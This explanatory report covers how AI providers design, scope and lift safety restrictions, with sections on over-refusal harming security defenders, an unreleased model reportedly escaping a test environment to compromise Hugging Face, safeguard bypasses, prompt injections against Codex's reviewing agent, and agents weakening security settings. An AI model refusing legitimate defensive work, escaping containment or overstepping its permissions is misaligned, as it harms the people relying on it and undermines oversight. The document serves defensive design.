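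Administrators also struggled to find out what was happening. Microsoft's service health page showed no problem in the writer's organisation, and one customer was told of a regional outage that nobody had reported. Microsoft later confirmed to TechRadar that it had "inadvertently generated security alerts" and said it had notified every affected customer. It found no sign that anyone had used the logged tokens without permission. Microsoft dated the alerts to 20 April, a day later than the administrator's logs, and did not say how many accounts were affected.

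The base-rate calculation treated each user's false alarm as a separate event, but in this failure a single fault produced false alarms for many users at once. Each organisation's rule worked as its administrators had intended, but all the rules relied on the same wrong alert. Leaving the decision to thousands of separate organisations offered no protection because none of them checked the evidence independently.

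A single fault that affects many accounts at once can lock out more legitimate users than years of ordinary false positives. Suppose a service has a million legitimate accounts and wrongly locks one in 100,000 each day, or about 3,650 a year. If a fault then falsely marks 1% of accounts as leaked, it causes 10,000 lockouts in one morning. Testing the detector on normal days would not reveal this risk.

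The case also weakens the argument for acting on a single decisive signal. A leaked password that still works is excellent evidence of danger, but an alert about one is only as reliable as the software that sends it. A quick check that the alert came from the usual process, or that alerts had not suddenly increased across many customers, would have tested the software rather than the user. It would have added little delay in responding to a real leak.

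An AI provider that uses Entra or a similar service to trigger a safe mode would have the same weakness. The company assistant in the earlier example enters safe mode when the login service reports a leaked password, so a fault like Microsoft's could restrict the assistant for many employees at once, even if the assistant itself were working correctly.

### Who bears the mistakes

False positives mainly affect people whose legitimate work or circumstances resemble an attacker's. They are best documented among biologists and security staff. Travellers and people who share accounts are also at risk because of how the triggers work, but there are no good public counts of how often they are restricted by mistake.

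Travellers may set off location checks, and they may also break a regional rule without meaning to. Anthropic bans accounts for violating its Supported Region Policy, among other reasons, so a customer who opens Claude while visiting an unsupported country might look like someone evading the restriction. Restricting that customer is a false positive only if the rules allow such use. Either way, the customer may most need help while away from the phone number or computer that would prove their identity.

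When people share an account, a flag raised by one person's activity can affect all of them. OpenAI says that whether users see a safety message can depend on recent account activity as well as the current request. Suppose five people share an account and each has an independent 1% chance a month of triggering a mistaken restriction. The account then has about a 4.9% chance of being restricted, nearly five times the risk each person would face alone. Sharing also makes an account look stolen, because requests come from several devices and places. Some providers forbid sharing, so the trigger may have correctly detected a broken rule but wrongly suggested theft.

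An average cost per mistake hides these differences. In the earlier cost example, falling back to a weaker model cost a legitimate user $5. Suppose that is true for 999 of every 1,000 wrongly flagged users, but the other is handling a cyberattack and loses $20,000 because of the delay. The average cost rises to about $25. Under the cost rule, fallback is then justified only if the probability of unauthorised use is at least about 0.4%, up from 0.08%. The probability in that example was 1.9%, so fallback is still justified. But one person bears about 80% of the total cost to legitimate users, and a designer who looked only at the average might never notice.

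### The complaint from defenders

Security staff object that safeguards can block their work during an attack, when they have the least time to find an alternative. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the networking company Cisco's security research group, gives the example of a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, but the change delayed its response.

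Investigators often have to give a model the attacker's code and commands, so their requests can easily resemble an attack. The Hugging Face case involved a refusal rather than a safe mode, Bianco's account of it is second-hand, and Cisco has an interest in the subject because it sells security services. The example still shows that a false positive can harm people other than the user who made the request, because a slower investigation may leave an intruder in the system for longer.

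Bianco argues that attackers don't face the same delay, because they can use openly available models with fewer restrictions or remove the safety training from a model they run themselves. Bianco adds that these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability, so defenders now put up with tighter restrictions for less benefit.

This argument is strongest for tasks that an open model does as well as a restricted one. Blocking those tasks barely slows a capable attacker but slows a defender who has no alternative ready. For tasks that only the strongest models can do, the restriction may deny attackers something valuable, but an open model is a poor substitute for defenders too. For each task, a provider should therefore compare how much the restricted model adds over an open one for attackers and for defenders. Explaining how known malware works, for example, probably deserves a lighter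 restriction than finding new flaws in a power company's network.

OpenAI responds that the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, and that the knowledge needed for penetration testing and malware analysis can also be used to cause harm. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it acknowledges that restrictions have created friction for people acting in good faith and that its monitors may affect security professionals while it adjusts them. It decided to add protections as a precaution and to interrupt verified users less often, and it aims for very few people to need verification. Anthropic defends its broad biology classifier similarly.

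Both sides describe a real problem, but neither has published the figures needed to compare the two: how much misuse the providers' restrictions prevent, and how often and for how long refusals delay defenders. Defenders can collect their own figures. Bianco recommends that security teams monitor how often their models refuse requests and have another model ready.

A team could estimate how often its usual model would refuse legitimate requests by running requests from past incidents through it. If the model refused 3% of them, an investigation that required 40 requests would have about a 70% chance of at least one refusal, assuming the refusals were independent. The team would also learn which tasks the model tends to refuse, and could prepare another way to do them before the next attack.

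## Limiting the reach of a restriction and restoring access

The reach of a restriction is how much a single trigger affects, from one request to every customer. Reach can matter more than severity, since moving a whole company to a weaker model may disrupt more work than suspending one employee. A system can keep the reach narrow only if it can tell suspicious activity from the rest, so designers have to decide in advance what the system will record about its users.

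| Reach | What the system must know | How an attacker gets round it | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | What the request contains | Tries again with new wording | Nobody |
| One conversation | Which requests belong together | Opens a new conversation | Nobody |
| One key | Which key sent each request | Uses another stolen key | Everyone whose software shares the key |
| One user | Which person is behind each request | Uses another account | Anyone who shares the login |
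| One project or workspace | Which team the user belongs to | Moves to another team's project | The rest of the team |
| One organisation | Which accounts belong to the same customer | Signs up as a new customer | Every colleague |
| Everyone | Nothing about the users | Uses another provider | Every customer |

How far a restriction should reach depends on what has gone wrong. If a key is stolen, disabling that key is the appropriate restriction. Restricting one conversation achieves little because the thief can open another, and restricting the whole organisation also stops colleagues whose keys are safe. If an agent is hijacked through an email, stopping that run and keeping other agents from reading the email is usually enough.

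Providers sometimes restrict whole organisations. Anthropic, for example, may put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing learn of the hold when they log in.

### Per-user identifiers

Identifying individual users can narrow a restriction, as OpenAI's API rules for its specialist cybersecurity models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, show. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer's software attaches a "safety_identifier", a code unique to each user, to every request, OpenAI may cut off only the affected person, after human review and warnings. Without these codes, it may cut off the whole organisation.

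Suppose one user at an organisation of 2,000 users triggers a restriction, and OpenAI revokes access for seven days. The organisation loses 14,000 user-days of service if OpenAI blocks everyone, but only seven if identifiers let it block that user alone. If each user has a one in 1,000 chance a year of triggering a mistaken restriction, the organisation should expect two a year, and would lose 28,000 user-days without identifiers or 14 with them.

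Identifiers can also prevent some mistaken restrictions. Suppose each of the 2,000 users produces one false flag every 20 days through honest work, which adds up to 100 a day. If the provider's threshold were 50 flags a day and it counted all the flags together, the organisation would cross the threshold daily, although no single user would come close. OpenAI does not publish its threshold. Anthropic's warnings to API customers depend on violations across the entire API account, so a large customer could have this problem there too.

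The customer's own software supplies the identifier, so it helps against a dishonest employee but is nearly useless against someone who has stolen the key. A thief can invent a new identifier for every request, or use a colleague's and get that person suspended. If requests made with one key suddenly carry hundreds of unfamiliar identifiers, the provider should stop relying on them and restrict the key itself.

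An identifier doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. The customer can assign each person a random code and keep the list that matches codes to people. But the code has to stay the same from day to day so that the provider can tell which requests came from the same person.

### From accounts to single requests

In Codex, OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. This would keep one false flag from affecting a user's unrelated work. However, a system that judges each request separately does not take earlier attempts into account. Suppose a check catches 95% of harmful requests, an attacker needs only one to get through, and the attempts are independent. Over 20 attempts, the attacker has a 64% chance of success. If the provider suspends the account after three flags, the chance falls to 14%, because the attacker fails whenever the check catches the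 first three attempts. The attacker can start again with a new account, but that takes time and may cost money.

OpenAI appears to have only partly narrowed its restrictions. Enough risky-looking requests can still trigger extra checks on a whole account, and OpenAI can still revoke API access to its cybersecurity models. Customers with zero data retention also face blocks on individual requests, probably because OpenAI has less stored material to review afterwards.

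A mixture is sensible. One flag should affect one request, and only a pattern of flags should affect the account.

### The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because of a government order, not because a detector had triggered. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the two models.

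The order did not bar US citizens, but they also lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied but objected that less capable public models could find the same vulnerabilities. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding.

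Nationality is hard to infer from the information an AI provider normally has. A network address suggests only where someone is, and an ordinary US driving licence does not show citizenship. Many people also use a model without an account with its provider. Advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), points out that the order could also cover models inside internal tools and autonomous agents. In those cases the provider may see only a company's API key, and the company would have to know the nationality of everyone whose requests its software passes on.

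Some customers regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, when the government approved a set of US organisations on 26 June. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, so it could restore access to named organisations without sorting the public into permitted and barred users. A list of permitted users can keep part of a service running when no one can reliably list the barred ones. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

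The same problem can arise in a security incident. If an intruder enters through a supplier, as in the Mythos Preview case, the provider can cut off that supplier alone if it has labelled the supplier's traffic. Otherwise, it may have to choose between leaving the intruder inside and shutting everyone out. Labelling suppliers, projects and keys would help in many more incidents than asking every user for a passport in case a government someday bars some nationalities. It also reveals much less about individuals, whereas collecting passports would be intrusive and would create a valuable target for thieves.

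### Letting a restriction expire

The simplest way to end a restriction is to set a time limit. OpenAI's rules for its cybersecurity models refer to a seven-day period, and customers who think the restriction is wrong can ask support to restore access sooner.

An intruder can wait for a timed restriction to expire. If the intruder uses a stolen key for one day before each trigger and then waits out a seven-day restriction, they are active one day in eight. That is much better than no restriction, but the intruder still has the key. An innocent user is also restricted for the full week, and may trigger the same classifier again by resuming the same work.

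Letting a restriction expire automatically therefore suits cases where the evidence of prohibited use is weak, because the pause slows an attacker and nobody is sure that anything needs fixing. It does not suit a stolen key or password, since neither becomes safe with time. If the restriction is triggered again soon after it ends, a person should review the case rather than the system automatically imposing a longer suspension.

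Time limits are more useful on the credentials themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page on its scheme for security professionals, requires organisations in the basic tier to replace API keys at least every seven days. If nobody notices the theft, a key stolen at a random moment in its week will work for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, that tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a short-lived credential.

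### Proving that the cause is gone

If a key has been stolen, replacing it is a better exit condition, and the provider can easily check that the old key no longer works. An intruder can still regain access if they also have an administrator's login and can create the replacement themselves, or if malicious software on a developer's computer copies each new key. The rightful owner may be unable to replace the key, for example because the engineer who installed it has left and nobody knows which programs use it.

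When the account itself may be compromised, the user has to prove their identity again. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Google logins rather than AI systems. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied over 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts and 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users, using data from 2017 and 2018. They found that 52% of legitimate users failed to sign in when challenged, but 97% got into their accounts within a short period. By the same measure, about 96% of users succeed with a password alone.

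The table shows some of the challenges. "Phishers" are attackers who tricked people into giving away their passwords.

| Challenge | Legitimate users who passed, familiar device or network | Legitimate users who passed, new device and network | Phishers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 35% | 38% | 99% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 45% | 62% | 96% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 22% | 5% | 92% |
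| Answer a security question | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| State the phone number on the account | 64% | 65% | 26% |
| State the last login location | 62% | 77% | 10% |

The easiest questions for owners were also the easiest for phishers, who can ask a victim for a phone number on the same fake page that collects the password. Most people who failed gave up or looked for a different challenge rather than answering wrongly, often perhaps because their phone was in another room. Among people on familiar devices who entered a text-message code, 98% got it right. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the experiment on familiar devices let people skip the challenge after five seconds and continue to their accounts. The figures for new devices may include a few hijackers.

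Preparation helps users pass a login challenge. People who had already chosen to use a second login step passed the text-message challenge 82% of the time, so a provider that expects to challenge its users should ask them to register a phone or security key long before anything goes wrong.

A failed challenge is weak evidence of an intruder. In the hypothetical service with a million sessions a day, the detector flags 95 intruders and about 5,000 legitimate users. Suppose the provider sends all of them a text-message code and the intruders do as badly as the phishers Google studied. About 91 intruders fail, but so do 1,900 legitimate users. Only 4.6% of those who fail are therefore intruders, which is too low to justify suspension in the earlier cost example. If the provider keeps the mild restriction in place and allows more attempts until 97% of the legitimate users have passed, about 150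 legitimate users and the 91 intruders remain. About 38% of the remaining users are then intruders, which is high enough to justify suspension. This assumes that the intruders gain nothing from the extra attempts, so the provider should limit how many it allows.

Failing a challenge should not lead to an easier one. Doerfler and colleagues report that Google picks the strongest challenge the owner should be able to solve and does not offer a weaker type after a failure. Otherwise, attackers would fail on purpose until they reached a question about the phone number. The strong challenges were less effective against targeted attackers, who concentrate on chosen victims. Text-message codes stopped 76% of their attempts, and phone prompts stopped 90%.

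### Checking an identity document

Some providers ask for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Many genuine people fail this test. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) had 3,991 people try five commercial products on their own phones. The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of them and the worst 53.1%. Rejections could happen at any stage, for example because a photo was poor, the software couldn't read the document or the face match failed.

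Some products' error rates differed between demographic groups. One product rejected 15.8% of participants overall but more than 21% of Black participants, and it also rejected people with darker skin more often. Another was unusually favourable to Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The study anonymised the products, so providers can't use it to choose a supplier, but they can ask suppliers for the same measurements. In tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of identity-checking systems verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

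Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that retrying with better lighting or a different document resolves most failures, and it offers a help form to people who run out of attempts. Anthropic does not accept scans or digital driving licences, so a traveller whose wallet has been stolen may have no way to pass.

An intruder might pass an identity check with a forged document or a manipulated video, but a thief who has taken over an unverified account could simply use their own passport. The check shows who someone is, but it can't show that they own the account unless the provider knows who owned it before. The provider should compare the result with a name, payment record or face it recorded earlier, and treat a first-time check on a suspicious account as inconclusive.

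Hardware keys are much harder to phish but easy to lose. OpenAI's verification programme requires individual members to use its Advanced Account Security, which turns off passwords and email recovery. Members who lose their sign-in methods can start recovery with a saved code, but must then wait 48 hours. This delay gives the owner a chance to notice that someone else has the code. Support staff can't bypass the process, so an impostor can't persuade them to, but an owner who loses every key and code may permanently lose the account.

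### Asking a person to review the restriction

Human reviewers can consider explanations that an automatic check can't, such as a contract to test a client's network. Reviews can also correct mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about one in ten appealed bans. But an intruder may convince a reviewer with a plausible story, especially if they have read the owner's email and know the names of colleagues and projects. Reviewers should therefore also call the owner on a previously registered number.

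The rightful owner of a hijacked account may be unable to appeal a ban. Anthropic requires people to log in to the banned account before they can use its appeal form. This keeps strangers from appealing on someone else's behalf, but it shuts out an owner whose password a thief has changed. Anthropic also warns that its replies are taking longer than normal. Providers need a separate appeal route for hijacked accounts, with its own deadline, where owners can prove ownership without the current password.

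The provider's suspicion should also determine what a restricted user can still do. Anthropic lets people it has banned for breaking its usage policy export their data, with limits that depend on the violation, which is fair to someone who needs months of work back. But if the provider suspects that an account is stolen, it should disable export until the owner has proved their identity, because the thief could otherwise use it to take the owner's conversations.

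### Verification programmes

A verification programme gives vetted users lighter restrictions. OpenAI launched one for security work in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The company has since divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. The Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work on some general models. The Red tier adds access to the specialist models and is open only to organisations.

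OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how access levels differ. Under standard access, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for a published flaw. With verified access, it wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website, and only the specialist model did so.

Individual applicants to Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and register a physical security key. OpenAI leaves the lighter restrictions off until an administrator or user turns them on, and organisations can limit them to particular roles and projects. These conditions keep the exemption narrow, as per-user identifiers do for a restriction.

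Anthropic has three access tiers for cybersecurity. Individuals can join only Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on their own systems, or Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. Two days is too long for a company already under attack, so defenders should apply for access before they need it.

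These programmes check who applied for access, but not who later uses it. An intruder can get the benefits by taking over an approved account or joining an approved company, and the Mythos Preview group reportedly got in with the help of someone who had legitimate contract work. A patient criminal group might also set up a front company. To make this harder, Anthropic asks small security-testing firms without recognised credentials for a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The registration requirement would also exclude an honest firm founded six months ago.

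Other legitimate applicants can fail for reasons they can't change. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days, but waiting won't change where a company is based. The program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't help researchers in other fields, such as toxicology.

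Approved users can lose access through someone else's mistake. Anthropic allows up to 75 people in Red Team Access, and if an organisation using its API console exceeds that number, every workspace loses the programme's access until the organisation is back within the limit. Adding a 76th person can therefore interrupt access for the other 75. Refusing to add that person would enforce the same limit without affecting the others.

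OpenAI made a larger mistake in August 2026. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user reports losing access after more than a month. Support blamed a technical fault and told the user to apply again, but the new application led to a message that the user was ineligible or that OpenAI couldn't verify their identity. Two others describe similar losses. OpenAI has since confirmed that it removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts while correcting a problem in its verification process, which it called "our error". It asked those users to reapply under current rules, with no guarantee of approval, and says support can't override a verification decision.

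The posts don't show how many users were affected, and some may no longer have been eligible. Even so, a provider that removes access by mistake should restore it while it checks again, unless it has evidence against the particular user. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user describes creating a new account because the old one could not meet the new security requirements. The identity check succeeded, but OpenAI still reported the user as ineligible or unverified. Designers should let approved users transfer their status between accounts after proving that they control both.

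### What EU law requires

Two EU laws may give restricted users a right to reasons or a human review, but neither covers every safe mode. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations that process personal data, including companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

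Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the provider relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require it to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so designers should check which version is in force.

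Whether a safe mode has a "similarly significant" effect under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on its consequences for the person. Getting one answer from a weaker model almost certainly doesn't qualify, but a week's suspension might if a freelancer needs the system to earn a living. Using an outside company's risk score may not avoid the rule. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a login service whose risk score automatically locks people out.

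The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers online services that carry or store users' content. Under Article 17, a hosting service that suspends a user because their content is illegal or breaks its terms must give a specific statement of reasons. It must state what the restriction is, how long it lasts, the facts and rule behind it, any use of automation, and how to challenge it. The duty applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, so a provider that withheld the facts for several days to avoid helping an attacker could violate Article 17.

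Article 17 of the EU Digital Services Act (DSA) probably doesn't cover a suspension caused only by an unfamiliar login, because that decision isn't about the user's content. A content classifier's flag is closer to what the article describes, but the article applies only if the DSA covers the service. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states the company's view that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the DSA.

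Article 20 adds a complaints system for online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public. Small companies are mostly exempt. Users must be able to complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so software alone can't decide it. Article 20 may not cover a chatbot conversation, because it is private, but it might cover a feature for publishing the chatbot's output.

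Building one process that would satisfy both laws is simpler than working out which applies while a user is locked out. The provider would immediately tell the owner, through a trusted channel, the reasons for the restriction and how long it is expected to last, and offer a review by someone with the power to reverse the decision.

### Restoring service after a leaked API key

Suppose a company's customer-service chatbot uses its own API key, and a developer accidentally publishes the key in public code. The provider disables the key within seconds, which stops the chatbot. The times below are measured from when the chatbot stops and are targets for a company with staff on call.

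| Time | Step | Owner | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Disable the leaked key, leave the company's other keys working, and alert two registered contacts by phone and email | Provider's automatic system | A test request with the old key fails |
| 10 minutes | Take charge of the incident and replace the chatbot with a page giving other ways to get help | Company's on-call engineer | The engineer has confirmed receipt. If nobody responds, the provider calls the second contact |
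| 20 minutes | From a computer not involved in the leak, look for new users, keys or contact details that nobody at the company can explain | Company's security lead | There are none |
| 40 minutes | Create a new key for the chatbot alone, with a low spending limit, and store it outside the code | On-call engineer | A test request succeeds |
| 1 hour | Restart the chatbot | Chatbot's product manager | It answers normally for 30 minutes |
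| 4 hours | Examine every request made with the old key since its publication | Security lead, with the provider's logs | The team has identified each request as the company's or a stranger's |
| 24 hours | Restore the normal spending limit | Security lead | The new key has sent no unexplained requests |
| 48 hours | Decide whether the leak exposed personal data and whether the company must notify a regulator | Company's privacy officer | The officer has recorded the decision and the reasons |
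| 7 days | Settle any fraudulent charges and add a check that blocks keys before developers publish code | Provider's billing team and company's head of engineering | The check stops a dummy key |

The search for unexplained users and keys comes before the key is replaced because an intruder with administrator access could copy the new key immediately. If the security lead finds anything suspicious, the chatbot stays off and the provider freezes changes to the administrator accounts until their owners have proved their identity. The 48-hour deadline leaves a day to spare, since the GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a personal data breach.

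The company can shorten the outage by keeping a spare key in a separate, secure place, disabled until the security lead activates it. It also needs a deputy for each of its own roles, or the chatbot could stay off all weekend because the only person who can approve a new key is on a flight.

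## Testing the mechanism against faults and attack

A recovery plan like this one depends on the safe mode having worked. Before anyone enables a safe mode, a reviewer should check what happens when part of it is missing, because the detector, the fallback model and the people who approve actions can all be unavailable when the system needs them.

The right response to a fault depends on what happens if the system does nothing. A chatbot that does nothing keeps a user waiting, but a machine in motion keeps moving, so blocking all its commands may be the most dangerous choice.

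### When part of the safe mode fails

If the detector stops responding, a chatbot can usually fail closed for the functions an attacker would most want and fail open for the rest. The company assistant in the earlier example does this when its login service is unavailable. A delivery robot that loses its detector should refuse new missions, but a separate onboard controller should keep it steering and braking. AuthGuard-R's pre-authorised emergency actions serve this purpose.

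OpenAI's Codex includes an automatic check that fails closed. Codex works inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with limited permissions, and a second agent can decide whether it may act outside. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* reproduces the description of a software change under which the action is denied if this reviewing agent times out, fails to start or returns malformed output. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the main agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Other designers should make the same distinction. Otherwise, an outage looks like many attacks in the logs and could raise the risk scores of innocent accounts.

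In the change described by Navigara, the reviewing agent normally runs on GPT-5.4, but if that model is unavailable, it runs on whatever model the main agent is using. The check still takes place, but the two agents are then more likely to make the same mistakes. A test that used only GPT-5.4 would not reveal this weakness.

A check that did not run can also look like one that passed. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges* warned that some users might not receive automated code reviews because of a disruption at GitHub. A team that treated a lack of comments as approval would have accepted unreviewed code. Although these reviews do not detect misuse, the same problem can affect checks that do, so a safe mode should require each check to report a pass rather than rely on the absence of a warning.

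If the fallback model runs out of capacity, a chatbot should fail closed and tell the user when to try again. If it switched back to the stronger model, an attacker could escape the restriction by keeping the fallback model busy. Customers of Anthropic's API can easily reserve too little capacity, because once a conversation has fallen back, its later requests usually go to the fallback model too. Suppose 20 conversations fall back in an hour and each continues for 20 more requests. A developer who counted refusals would plan for 20 requests, but the fallback model would receive 420. A moving machine can't wait for capacity, so its fallback controller needs its own onboard computing power.

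If the approver is absent, an action awaiting approval should wait and eventually expire. If the system approved it automatically after an hour, an attacker could get it through by acting at night, when no one is reviewing. A restriction awaiting review needs a different rule, because the delay harms a user who may be innocent. If the evidence is weak, such as a few flagged requests, the restriction should lapse at the deadline. If a leaked password still works, it should stay in place and a deputy should take the case.

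A fast machine can't wait for approval to react. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres while someone takes ten seconds to answer. The car has to reach a safe stop without a reply, and a person can decide afterwards whether it may set off again.

The customer's software may also fail to recognise a restricted answer. Claude's API returns a refusal as a normal response, sometimes after the model has written part of an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard that part. For a chatbot, failing closed means showing an error instead of half an answer. An agent needs a further test, because the unfinished text may include a tool request, which the program must not carry out. A robot that receives half a plan should not start it. Stopping immediately could leave the robot blocking a doorway, so it can follow its last complete plan for a fixed time and then move to a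 safe position.

### Setting off the safe mode on purpose

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* that weaknesses in safety mechanisms can expose a system to exploitation. An attacker may trigger a safe mode to deny service to someone else or to reach a fallback model that is easier to manipulate.

Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could disable a satellite by deliberately setting off its tamper alarm. An office assistant has a similar weakness if its classifiers examine every file it reads. Suppose 500 employees use a shared folder, and an outsider gets a file into it whose text triggers the safe mode. If the trigger restricts every employee whose assistant opens the file, it could restrict all 500. If the system blocks only the file and stops only the runs that read it, everyone's other work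 continues. Employees should still be able to open the file themselves, or an attacker could make any document unavailable by adding a paragraph to it.

Designers should also limit the effect of repeated triggers. OpenAI ends a Codex agent's current turn after a reviewing agent denies three of its actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 reviewed in that turn. This prevents endless attempts without affecting the rest of the account. If the reviewing agent wrongly denied 1% of actions at random, any three successive reviews would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending the turn by mistake. Real mistakes will cluster more, because a wrongly denied agent may well try something similar. Users can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewing agent examines it again and may still refuse.

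A provider needs another limit that covers all its accounts. Suppose it normally suspends five accounts an hour and the number rises to 200. The cause may be an attacker or a fault like the one that locked out Microsoft customers. The system could apply only its mildest restriction to new cases and alert a person. It should not stop restricting accounts altogether, because the surge may be cover for a real intrusion.

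Some attackers will try to reach the fallback model because it is easier to manipulate. Being less capable does not make the fallback safe enough, so it has to meet a safety standard of its own. A reviewer should ask for the results of the same attacks on the normal system and the safe mode, and reject the design if any kind of attack succeeds more often in the safe mode. The tests should include conversations that switch models partway through an answer, because the weaker model then continues text it did not write. If no available fallback passes when acting as an agent, the safe mode should also remove the tools that send, share or delete.

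Oesch and colleagues argue that testers should adapt their attacks to the defence, and that anyone claiming a defence is secure should state the attacker's budget, such as time, equipment and number of queries. If testers fail to get past the trigger in one afternoon, that is weak evidence of security, much weaker than if five people who knew the rules had failed with two weeks and 50,000 requests.

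### Testing in stages

Replaying past traffic is the easiest test, and it can't interrupt anyone's work. The team runs the trigger on recorded sessions and counts how many legitimate ones it would have restricted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested the Codex reviewing agent on a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. Its task was to spot harmful actions by an agent, so the result isn't evidence of how well a trigger would detect a stolen account.

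A user's approval doesn't prove that an action was safe. Trębacz and colleagues note that people approve commands because they are tired or don't understand the consequences, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials. Past sessions that a team assumes are legitimate may also include intruders nobody noticed.

Recorded traffic also contains few dangerous cases, so Trębacz and colleagues added synthetic ones. The reviewing agent denied 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also covered attacks that delete or alter data, although the researchers considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. In cases with no attacker, where the agent under review went too far, for example by weakening security settings, the rate was 90.3%. People and AI systems trying to defeat the reviewing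 agent still found ways to mislead it.

A replay can't show how users would react, and a conversation recorded with the stronger model would have gone differently after a fallback. The next test is a trial on live traffic in which the system records each trigger but restricts nobody. It shows whether the detector keeps up at busy times and how many alerts arrive together. In the earlier example of a million sessions a day, the detector would record about 5,095 flags daily. If staff investigated 200 of them at random, they could expect to find only about four intruders. The trial should include a public holiday and a product launch, when normal behaviour changes. If it reveals a leaked password that still works, staff should disable the password immediately, even though the trial otherwise restricts nobody.

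The team can then enforce the safe mode for a small share of users, starting with the mildest restriction. It should choose whole organisations at random, so that colleagues have the same rules. With 1% of the example service's traffic, the detector would wrongly flag about 50 sessions a day. A daily count of 80 would be hard to explain by chance, so the team could set that as the threshold for stopping the release. Although a staged release is a good test of false positives, it is a very poor test of detection, because the same 1% would contain only about one unauthorised session a day.

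The team should also count the users who turn protections off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which lets it run almost any program there. They argue that frequent requests for approval push people towards such shortcuts. A safe mode that interrupts honest users too often could therefore make the system less secure.

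Drills test the people as well as the software. A company could have a tester use a copied key on a Saturday night, when the usual approver is away and the login service is unavailable. The tester, posing as the owner, and the real owner would then both try to restore access. The drill should use test accounts and harmless data, and continue until the owner has full service again, because stopping when the alarm sounds would not test the conditions for leaving safe mode.

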